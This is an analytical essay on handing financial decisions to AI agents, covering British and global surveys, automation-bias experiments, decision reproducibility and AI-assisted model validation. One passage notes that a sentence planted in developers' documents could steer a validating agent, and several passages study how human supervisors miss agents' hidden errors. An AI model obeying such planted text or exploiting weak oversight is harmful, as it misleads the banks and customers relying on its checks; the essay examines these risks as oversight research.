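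The 46% may matter more than the 2%, because an agent that acts within fixed rules can already refuse a loan without a person's involvement. The figures don't show how many firms let agents make such decisions, because an agent that files documents by rule counts the same as one that refuses loans.

Other surveys define autonomy more loosely. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in Britain. The two results are mostly consistent if "autonomy" means anything beyond recommending, because between 46% and 70% of the British firms had agents that did more than recommend, depending on how many firms are counted in more than one of the lower three rows of the table.

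British firms mostly use agents for office productivity and coding. DIGIT reports that 16% use them for automated messages to customers, and 34% either do so or plan to in the coming year. Even including such plans, at most 9% use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

One would expect this pattern if thresholds limited AI to lower levels of autonomy, but firms might behave the same way without outside rules. A programmer can correct an agent's code before anyone uses it, whereas a bank may never recover a payment to the wrong account. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, neither the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs nor the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater let AI decide trades by itself. The American guidance on model risk was written for banks, and since April it has not covered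 agents even at banks. If hedge funds also keep AI from deciding trades, bank rules are probably not the main reason. Four firms are too few to support a general conclusion, though, and a firm bears most of the losses from its own trading mistakes. A bank might be less careful with loan refusals, where the applicant bears much of the loss.

### Two different 2% figures

The previous edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reports a figure of 2% for full autonomy. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the match does not show that nothing changed in two years.

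The same percentage can mean different numbers of fully autonomous AI systems, depending on whether it is a share of systems or of firms. Suppose 100 firms have ten AI systems each. If 2% of the systems are fully autonomous, there are 20 of them, belonging to anywhere from two to 20 firms. If 2% of the firms have a fully autonomous system, there may be only two such systems, or 0.2% of the total.

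The two editions also differ in scope, since the 2024 question covered every kind of AI and the 2026 figures cover agents. The most common type in 2024 was gradient boosting, a conventional machine learning method that many lenders use for scoring. A model that rejected loan applications on its own could have counted as fully autonomous in 2024, but it would not count as an agent in 2026. In the 2024 survey, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. Firms were already using conventional models to make decisions before agents arrived, so the 2026 figures leave out part of the handover of decisions to AI.

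The share of firms using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but the regulators caution that the surveys differed in respondents and scope. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, 50 of them UK banks.

### Dependence on suppliers

Firms are buying more of the systems that matter most to them. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. This makes it possible to compare the chance that a bought system is highly material with the same chance for one built in-house:

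(0.53 / 0.39) / (0.47 / 0.61) ≈ 1.8

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 1.1. Bought systems were then about as likely as the firms' own to be rated highly material, and two years later they were almost twice as likely. Some of this increase may reflect the change in respondents, since each firm rates the systems it uses.

Firms know less about third-party systems than about their own, as respondents to the 2024 survey acknowledged. In 2026, only 24% claimed deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. Firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance to a regulator, so the 24% is more likely to be too high than too low. So for many of the most important systems, the validator has to rely on what the supplier says about its own product.

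Written policies are also much more common than checks on systems in use. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had a firm-wide policy or set of standards for AI, but only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and around half reviewed their systems periodically. Without monitoring, a bank may not notice when a supplier's update makes an approved model worse. At a roundtable, heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies told the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation.

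This is displacement in the sense that work and knowledge have moved to the supplier, which builds the system, does much of the testing, and usually works under lighter rules than the bank. But the bank still decides on the loan, remains responsible for it, and keeps most of the liability. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator would use its existing rules on senior managers and customers' interests to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents.

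It is harder to show that thresholds caused the move towards bought systems. Purchases grew fastest where validation is strictest, as they would if banks were buying systems to escape validation. However, banks must validate bought models too, which is harder when the vendor keeps the design secret. When asked what constrains their use of third-party AI, 40% of firms named information security and operational resilience, and 34% named limited transparency. Strict validation should therefore push banks towards building their own systems.

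Generative AI is a more likely cause of banks' dependence on outside suppliers. In 2024, 17% of use cases relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories differ slightly, but relabeling alone can't explain so large an increase. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, so banks usually have to buy access. Thresholds probably did not drive banks to these suppliers, but dependence on the suppliers weakens the thresholds.

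Reliance on a few suppliers also increases the risk that many firms' systems fail at once. The three largest suppliers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. The latest comparable figures for AI models are from 2024, when the top three suppliers made up 44% of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. According to the Bank of England (2026), some firms expect switching suppliers to become harder as they build agents into their core processes. A bank would then have no quick way to replace a faulty model if its supervisor wanted it to.

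The FCA has begun to address suppliers as well as banks. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents for finance. It was published four weeks after the survey, so the survey answers could not reflect it.

### Fintechs and traditional institutions

If thresholds slow handover at banks, newer firms under lighter rules should be ahead. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Its survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 628 organisations active in 151 jurisdictions. The respondents were 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional institutions, and a remainder of AI vendors and regulators.

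In the survey, 57% of fintechs and 45% of traditional institutions had adopted agentic AI, counting those running pilots. Most of the gap between the two groups disappears when pilots are excluded.

| | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting or using agents | 57% | 45% |
| Using agents beyond a pilot | 25% | 23% |
| Of those piloting or using agents, share beyond a pilot | 43% | 48% |

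With samples of this size, a difference of two percentage points in deployment could easily be chance. The last row, calculated from the survey's counts, shows that among institutions that had tried agents, a slightly larger share of the traditional ones were using them beyond a pilot. A threshold normally applies when a firm wants to move from a trial to real decisions, so if thresholds held traditional institutions back, fewer of their pilots should have led to deployment. The result therefore counts against the idea that rules keep traditional institutions from deploying agents, at least for agents in general.

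The survey doesn't show that rules have no effect. A bank that expects trouble with validation may never start a pilot, or may choose only projects that are sure to pass, such as an agent that summarises meetings. Fintechs may also have more recent pilots that have not had time to grow. The survey also does not separate agents that approve loans from those that write code, so the effect of a strict limit on loan decisions might not appear in the table.

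The wider gap in pilots is also a poor measure of the rules' effect. Many fintechs work under financial regulation too, and they differ from banks in other ways. They are younger and tend to have newer software. Traditional institutions were about twice as likely as fintechs to run AI on their own computers or a local cloud, and 49% of them named the availability and quality of data as an obstacle to AI, compared with 34% of fintechs. A bank with customer records in five old systems would struggle to give an agent the information it needs, no matter how lenient its validators were.

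In the Cambridge survey, 57% of firms with at least 50 employees had piloted or deployed agents, compared with 47% of smaller ones. Fintechs are usually smaller than banks, so the gap in adoption between them might be wider among firms of equal size. A better test, which the published results don't include, would compare fintechs of similar age and size that need a licence with those that don't.

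Moving business from banks to fintechs would also do little to spread the risk among suppliers, since 85% of fintechs and 64% of traditional institutions used OpenAI's models. A borrower who leaves her bank for an online lender may encounter the same model there, with the same faults. Supervisors would often be unable to detect this overlap, because only 18% of the regulators surveyed collected data on firms' dependence on third-party AI.

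### What firms say holds them back

The Cambridge researchers also asked what made AI difficult to adopt, and let respondents choose several answers. Financial firms most often named a shortage of AI talent (41%) and problems with data (40%). Money and other resources came next at 29%, followed by technology and infrastructure at 28% and the difficulty of measuring results at 24%. Regulation and the legal environment came sixth, at 23%. Almost the same share of AI vendors, 24%, named it as an obstacle for their clients. Regulators named the legal environment more often, with 35% calling it an obstacle to their own use of AI.

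On this evidence, regulation is a secondary obstacle to adopting AI, but respondents were not asked about letting it act. A bank whose agent already recommends loan decisions has a working product, usable data and staff who can run it, so if it won't let the agent refuse an applicant, a shortage of talent is unlikely to be the whole reason. Data and skills may explain why some firms have no agents, but they are a much weaker explanation for why 80% of British firms have agents that recommend and only 2% have agents with broad autonomy.

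The Cambridge survey suggests that many firms could buy more autonomy than they use, so the available products do not seem to be the limit either. Half of the vendors surveyed sold systems that could act without prior approval, either with a person watching or with no person involved. The share was 60% among vendors that specialise in finance and 44% among the others. Burges Salmon took its remark about "higher autonomy" for specialised products from this survey. The figures describe the most autonomous setting a product allows, which customers may never switch on.

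Reliability, liability and regulation are therefore the likelier reasons for keeping an agent at a lower level. In the 2024 British survey, firms rated the safety, security and robustness of AI models as the largest constraint apart from regulation. The largest regulatory constraint was data protection and privacy, ahead of the rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and the FCA's duty on firms to look after consumers. Firms thus worried about reliability, but the rules they found most restrictive were mainly about other things.

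At three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that cautious "second-line" risk staff, who check the work of the business units, may delay AI projects. They attributed this to a shortage of people who understood the technology and to the wish to demonstrate fully that the firm had met supervisors' expectations. This is the clearest sign in these sources of a threshold slowing handover, though participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive.

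Yet the same firms supported the rules. Several called SS1/23, the British supervisory statement on model risk, a pragmatic way to adopt AI responsibly, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. These views are compatible because a flexible rule lets the bank decide what proof is enough, and a risk manager who will have to defend that decision may ask for more than the supervisor would. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but several participants thought this would not be sustainable as agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

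Other delays had little to do with reliability. Suppliers did not always know what regulated firms needed in a contract, so negotiations took longer. Data protection law sometimes required a formal impact assessment before a project could go ahead. International firms had to follow different rules in Britain, the United States and the EU. The Bank hosted the meetings and officials from the FCA and the Treasury observed them, which may have influenced these answers. Many of the complaints about rules concerned privacy law and foreign regulation, which the hosts had not written.

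Unclear rules can also hold firms back. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of financial firms gave high priority to clearer regulatory guidance, three times the share that named regulation as an obstacle. In the same report, Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee of the Bank for International Settlements describe a series of workshops with supervisors and financial institutions. Participants saw little appetite for generative or agentic AI in high-stakes uses, and noted that banks were cautious partly because some supervisors had not issued detailed guidance. Participants at the British roundtables took a different view, perhaps because British firms already had a supervisory statement they liked. Where guidance is missing, a clear threshold might speed up the handover of decisions to AI.

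Opinions about liability were divided, although it was not among the six most common obstacles. Asked who should be primarily accountable for harm from AI, 38% of regulators in the Cambridge survey chose the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was that accountability should depend on the case.

How liability is divided can change how much autonomy is worth granting. In the earlier example, the bank lost $1,000 from each error and broke even at an AI error rate of 3.95%. If the supplier paid half of each loss, the bank would break even at 7.9%. Shared liability could therefore lead a bank to accept a less reliable system, unless the supplier made its own demands in return. Regulators hold the institution responsible, which gives banks a financial reason to limit the AI's autonomy even where no rule requires it.

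### What the answers can show about cause

The last obstacle to be cleared determines when a handover happens, but a firm's list of obstacles does not show which one was last. For example, two banks could both list data and regulation as obstacles, even though validation finished last at only one of them.

Managers are also more likely to name problems they have already met, so the 23% for regulation may be too low if banks that are still cleaning their data don't yet know how long validation will take. But some managers may find it convenient to blame regulation for delays that have other causes, which would inflate the figure. Some answers also fit several categories. When a validator rejects a model because the data are poor, the firm could reasonably name data, regulation or reliability.

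The firms that responded may also be unrepresentative. Participation in the Cambridge survey was voluntary, and the researchers warn that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. In Britain, 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the full questionnaire. If none of those 91 had agents, the share among all 196 would be 43%, and if all of them did, it would be 89%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the reported 80% could be well off for these 196 firms, and it is even less reliable for British finance as a whole. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early-2025 government survey that found a much lower rate of AI use than the regulators' 2024 survey did.

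These problems affect some findings more than others. Responses from volunteers can show that a practice exists. A better sample would probably still show far more firms letting AI make recommendations than granting it broad autonomy, because firms enthusiastic about AI are likely to grant the most autonomy. The ranking of obstacles is less reliable, since firms that never reached a pilot may have different problems and be less likely to respond.

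Regulators could learn more by asking each firm about the last system it considered giving more autonomy. The firm would report when the product worked, when the data were ready, when the cost became acceptable, and when the validators approved it or why they refused. Those dates would show which step finished last. Neither survey can show the effect of the April 2026 change in US guidance, because the Cambridge researchers finished collecting answers three months earlier and the British survey covers only one side of the comparison.

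## Experiments on human review and validation

Of the British firms that described their agents, 22% had some that must wait for a person's approval. That person formally makes the decision, but whether they do in practice depends on how they respond when the agent is wrong. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving reviewers bad advice.

A reviewer may accept a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call automation bias, or override advice that was right. Automation bias predates modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. A rule that a person must approve each loan refusal reduces errors only if that person corrects more errors than she introduces.

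### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to beat this baseline when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone outperformed people.

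This is a demanding comparison, because a loan officer with AI could do better than one without it and still count as a loss if the AI alone did better. But it suits a bank deciding whether to let a system refuse loans by itself. By this measure, human approval also fits poorly with a reliability threshold, because the more accurate a system has to be before the bank may use it, the more likely it is to be better than its reviewer, and the less the reviewer can add.

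One objection is that participants in such experiments get little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should build learning into their designs and test its effect. A loan officer who works with the same system for years might well do better than a volunteer, but she would learn slowly because loans take years to go bad.

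The AI in most of these experiments is also out of date. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three later randomised trials in which doctors used large language models. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with access to a model made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after making their own assessment. Even when doctors improved, they did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

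### Trials with planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped, but they still misrated more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

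A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell to about 62%. That is much higher than the radiologists' accuracy, but these doctors had just been trained to evaluate AI output.

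Other researchers have used an AI system's own mistakes, which are more realistic than planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their answers. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

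In 48 of those decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Designers add citations so that people can check an answer, but here doctors often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so part of the difference may be because the questions with convincing citations were harder. The researchers' figures also imply that the system alone answered about 87.5% of a large subset of the questions correctly, more than the doctors achieved with its help.

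Two studies of pathologists seem to differ on how often AI advice makes judgements worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while good advice corrected a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations.

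Part of the gap may come from the denominator. Both figures are shares of all cases, and most cases offer no chance to be misled because the AI is right. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, even a reader who always follows it can be misled in at most 2%. A low figure can therefore mean that the readers were careful or that the AI was accurate. To learn whether people are still deciding, researchers have to look only at the cases where the AI was wrong.

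### Loans, investments and debts

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested for unfairness in the largest experiment with bankers, asking 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some got recommendations from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow them. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

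The bankers are less at fault than this may suggest, because an officer who reads one file at a time can't see that a system refuses women slightly more often than equally reliable men. The pattern appears only across thousands of files, where a validator with the whole data set can detect it. For this kind of error, checking the model before use works better than any amount of human sign-off afterwards.

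In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to reject its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Whether an override counts as a mistake therefore depends on whose loss one measures, and how a bank pays its loan officers can undo the review that a rule requires.

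Human review can work. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a study with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality.

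The most favourable result comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to do these checks and gave half of them an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the case file. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this difference could be due to chance.

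The task probably explains much of this. The file either contains the date of the last payment or it doesn't, and a student can check a quoted line faster than she can find it among 55 pages. A prediction that an applicant will repay can't be checked this way, because the answer isn't written in her file.

Worledge and colleagues also looked at how the Los Angeles court had performed without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, they found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had granted all six. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on a case and must verify more than a dozen requirements, whereas the students had ten minutes and a checklist. Human approval can therefore be a formality even without AI if the institution gives reviewers too little time.

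### What a 30% catch rate leaves

Suppose the bank's loan system is wrong in 2% of cases and the officer who approves its decisions catches 30% of the errors. That leaves 2% × 0.7 = 1.4%. If she also overturns some correct decisions, the final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

where e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors she catches, and f the share of correct decisions she overturns. The table shows what happens to 10,000 applications.

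| The officer | System errors left | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Catches 30%, overturns nothing | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Catches 30%, overturns 0.5% of correct decisions | 140 | 49 | 189 |
| Catches 30%, overturns 1% of correct decisions | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| Catches 60%, overturns 1% of correct decisions | 80 | 98 | 178 |

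With a catch rate of 30%, her review adds more errors than it removes if she overturns more than about 0.6% of correct decisions. That limit falls as the system improves. In the second row, where she overturns no correct decisions, she changes 60 decisions in 10,000. The system determines the other 9,940, which also carry her name.

A reviewer's catch rate may fall as errors become rare. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases and she catches 60% of the errors, leaving 80. If a new version halves the system's error rate, she may find nothing wrong for weeks and begin to skim. If her catch rate then drops to 10%, 90 errors remain, 10 more than with the old version.

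The human trials cannot show how steep this drop is, because their AI was wrong far more often than a bank would accept: in 12 of 40 mammograms and in three of six cases. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate in a test of AI reviewers, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against company accounts. Under its instructions, looking up one line took three minutes and missing an error lost ten hours. Looking up all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. The model checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common.

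A person who checks less as errors grow rare may therefore be using her time sensibly, at least from her employer's point of view. In the earlier example, a loan decision cost $20 of an officer's time. If reviewing the system's decision takes her about a quarter less time, as it did the law students, it costs $15. At a catch rate of 30%, she prevents 0.006 errors per file, which saves the bank $6 if an error costs it $1,000, so the bank loses about $9 on each review. But wrongly refusing the van loan costs the bank and the applicant a combined $15,300, and by that measure each review prevents about $92 of harm. A rule requiring review can be worth having even though no bank would adopt it voluntarily, but a bank that resents the cost will be tempted to give its officers only four minutes per file.

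### Supervising an agent at work

Approving an agent's work is harder than approving a recommendation, because the error may be in a step that the final result does not show. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence stayed the same.

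Better displays have not yet solved the problem of missed errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they read the usual log of the agent's actions. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

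This suggests that an officer who sees only the loan agent's finished contract would rarely notice that the agent misread a payslip five steps earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs misses too much and some actions are irreversible. For the bank, that would mean stopping the agent after it reads the payslip and before it sets the price. Each stop uses up some of the time the bank hoped to save.

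### Reconstructing a decision afterwards

An auditor might later examine a refusal that nobody examined properly when the agent made it, but the bank has to show how the agent reached that decision. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) tested how well past decisions survive changes to the system.

Han gave 32 invented cases on credit, trading, money laundering and portfolios to four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released over 185 days. The second version gave the same answers as the first. The third and fourth each matched the first on 29 of the 32 cases (90.6%), but they differed from it on different cases. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a stock instead of buying it, so the newer answers may have been better. But a bank using the third version could not have reproduced all the first version's decisions in order to explain them. Anthropic had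 also withdrawn a setting that reduces random variation in the answers, which a bank would want for such a test.

The problem also occurs with simpler models. Han fitted a simple statistical model to real applications for home equity credit, then refitted it with a third more data. The two versions ranked applicants equally well by the usual measure, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. One applicant's estimated risk moved from 55.8% to 54.9%, across the 55% line between refusal and referral to a person. If the bank had kept only the new version and was asked about her refusal a year later, rerunning the model would produce a referral instead. A bank can easily avoid this with a conventional scorecard by storing the old version, but it cannot store a language model that runs on a supplier's computers.

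A model can give reproducible results and still make poor decisions. One small language model gave the same answers and records every time Han ran it on 32 real applications, but it approved all 32, including 12 that the statistical model had refused. Decisions also depend on how a bank arranges its agents. The same model working alone and as a chain of ten agents reached the same decision in only 16 of 32 invented cases, although each arrangement always repeated its own decisions. A validator who approved one arrangement would therefore have learned little about the other.

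Han concludes that a bank should give an agent only as much authority as it can later account for, and should approve it again after every material change. This would in effect make record-keeping a strict threshold, since suppliers control much of the information the bank would need to keep. One objection is that loan officers do not meet this threshold. An officer who sees the same file again six months later may well decide differently, and her notes may not give her real reason, though she can answer questions. For a credit refusal, a full record of the data, the rules and the intermediate results would probably satisfy most examiners, even if nobody could rerun the model.

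### When AI helps to validate AI

Validators are short of time, and language models can read a developer's documentation, run tests and draft findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, points out that a bank can easily overrate this help. Before using an agent, the bank has to digitize its records and write automated tests. Those steps find many faults without any AI, but a bank that compares the new process with the old manual one credits the agent with all of them.

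The proposed solution is to run the automatic tests first and credit the agent only with what they missed. To test this, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit scorecard with five faults among them. The automatic tests reported three faults, including a wrong weight that turned a refusal into an approval, but missed the other two. In one, the developer's note called the scorecard's estimates acceptable although it predicted 20 defaults for a group of borrowers that had 45. In the other, a study of the scorecard's inputs lacked the evidence needed to tell whether location was standing in for membership of a particular group.

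Simple scripts then stood in for different agents. One repeated the automatic tests' results. By the usual count it found three of the five faults, but it found neither of the two that mattered. Another accepted whatever the developers had written and got the same score. Adding a check for the 45 defaults to the bank's tests raised the first script's score to four out of five, though the script itself was unchanged.

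No real agent has taken this test yet, so it gives no evidence about how good agents are at validation. It does show how easily a bank could fool itself, because earlier versions of the test passed all of their own checks despite nine defects that made results look better than they were. One version gave credit for any answer in the right format. The planned pilot has only 12 families of cases. Even if an agent made no serious mistake in any of them, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12), the exact formula behind the rule of three).

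The agent may also cost more than it saves. If setting it up costs $100,000, each use costs $100 and a validator's hour costs $150, the agent has to save more than 67 hours per validation at a bank that does ten validations, or 14 hours at a bank that does fifty, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work.

One advantage of AI reviewers over people is that a bank can set how thoroughly they check. In *Counting the Bandages*, the model caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A bank can require nine lookups on every file, and the reviewer will not start to skim after a month with few errors. Faster validation would also help when suppliers update a model every six weeks but validation takes ten. If checking a model against a threshold took days instead of months, the threshold would delay handover less and could be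 just as strict.

The check could stop being independent. An agent built on the same language model as the system it examines may share its blind spots. The agent also reads the developers' documents, so a sentence planted there could steer it. The validator who signs the agent's report is in the same position as the loan officer who signs the refusal. If she catches 30% of the agent's mistakes, the bank has handed the agent part of the decision about what AI may decide. To guard against this, Ahmadi Achachlouei's design lets the agent propose findings but never approve a model, waive a test or rate a fault's severity, and it keeps a version of the process that works without the agent.

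### Should regulators rely on human approval?

In May 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, think human review of individual AI outputs is not enough. They consider it more important that someone be accountable for the whole process. On the same day, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quoted an official of the European Banking Authority who wants human bankers to always be able to explain how they use AI and how it reaches its results.

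Firms were also divided. At a June meeting, members of an expert group that advises the British regulators said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this is not practical everywhere (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They suggested exercises to anticipate how a system could fail. Yet one of the group's workshops had just presented the human in the loop as a way to make generative AI explainable.

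The experiments support the doubters' point that human approval does not catch errors reliably enough for a regulator to count it as proof that a system is safe. There are still three reasons to keep human approval.

Human review can provide accountability. If a bank officer approved the refusal, the applicant has someone to question, and the officer has a motive to read the file. But the bank can also deflect blame onto her. It would be unfair to blame her for missing errors that most people miss, especially if the bank decided how many files she handles in an hour. British rules already make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and that manager, unlike the officer, can change the system.

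Requiring approval also gives the officer a chance to stop the agent. This is valuable even if the officer catches few ordinary errors, because some failures are obvious. An agent that tries to send the same £9,000 to forty accounts would alarm almost anyone. Approval matters most before an action that nobody can undo, so it makes sense to require it for large payments but not for requests for another payslip.

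The last reason is that a bank can switch off a faulty system only if enough people still have the skill to do its work. Approving decisions that are nearly always right may not keep officers in practice, so they would have to decide some applications without seeing the system's answer. At a bank with 200,000 applications a year, each taking twenty minutes, deciding them all takes about forty full-time officers. Reserving 5% of applications for unaided decisions would provide full-time work for two. The bank would have to spread those applications among many more people and accept that each was slightly out of practice.

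*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to make approval more than a formality. Reviewers can be given a manageable workload, record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree. Auditors can check a sample of approvals. These measures are sensible but not sufficient. The doctors in the dermatology study had already committed to an answer, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones.

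Banks could plant errors, as the researchers did, to measure how many their officers catch. If a bank slips 100 wrong decisions into its officers' queues over a year, and stops each one before it reaches a customer, a true catch rate of 30% would be measured at between about 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to distinguish officers who check decisions from those who simply approve them. Regulators demand evidence that the model works but usually trust, without evidence, that the person approving its decisions catches errors. They could also ask for that person's catch rate and, where it is close to zero, hold the system to the standard they would set if it acted alone.

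## Cases from lending, car testing, trading and customers' own AI agents

A bank that had to measure how many errors its loan officers catch would have one more reason to leave some decisions to a firm without that duty. Whether such displacement does net harm depends on how many decisions move, which can't be worked out from theory. Past cases give some idea of how many move and what regulators did afterwards.

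### Mortgages after the financial crisis

Economists have measured displacement most carefully in US home loans. Between 2007 and 2015, the share of new mortgages made by shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits, rose from roughly 30% to 50%. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) asked how much of this growth came from stricter rules for banks and how much from better technology at online lenders.

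The study examined four changes that increased the burden on banks. Capital requirements rose, and holding the right to collect payments on a mortgage became more expensive. Banks also faced lawsuits over loans from before the crisis. Finally, Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for leniency, and many of its lenders came under the OCC. Each change affected some places more than others because their local banks were more exposed to it.

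That allows a comparison known as difference in differences. Suppose shadow banks' share rises from 30% to 45% in a county whose banks are heavily exposed to a new rule, and from 30% to 38% in a county whose banks are not. If the share would otherwise have risen equally in both counties, the rule accounts for 7 of the 15 percentage points in the first. In all four comparisons, banks shrank where the burden had grown more, and Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks partly filled the gap.

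Their model of the mortgage market attributes about 60% of the national growth in shadow banking to regulation and about 30% to technology, though the split depends on the model's assumptions. Regulation also had the larger share in a 2017 draft, which Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* describes as attributing up to 55% to regulation and 35% to technology.

The 60% is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation explains, so it doesn't show that 60% of AI decisions will leave the banks if regulators impose a reliability threshold. If shadow banks gained 20 points of the market, regulation explains about 12. Those 12 points would be 80% of the loans banks gave up because of the rules if banks gave up 15 points' worth, and 50% if they gave up 24. The break-even condition needs the share of given-up loans that moved to shadow banks.

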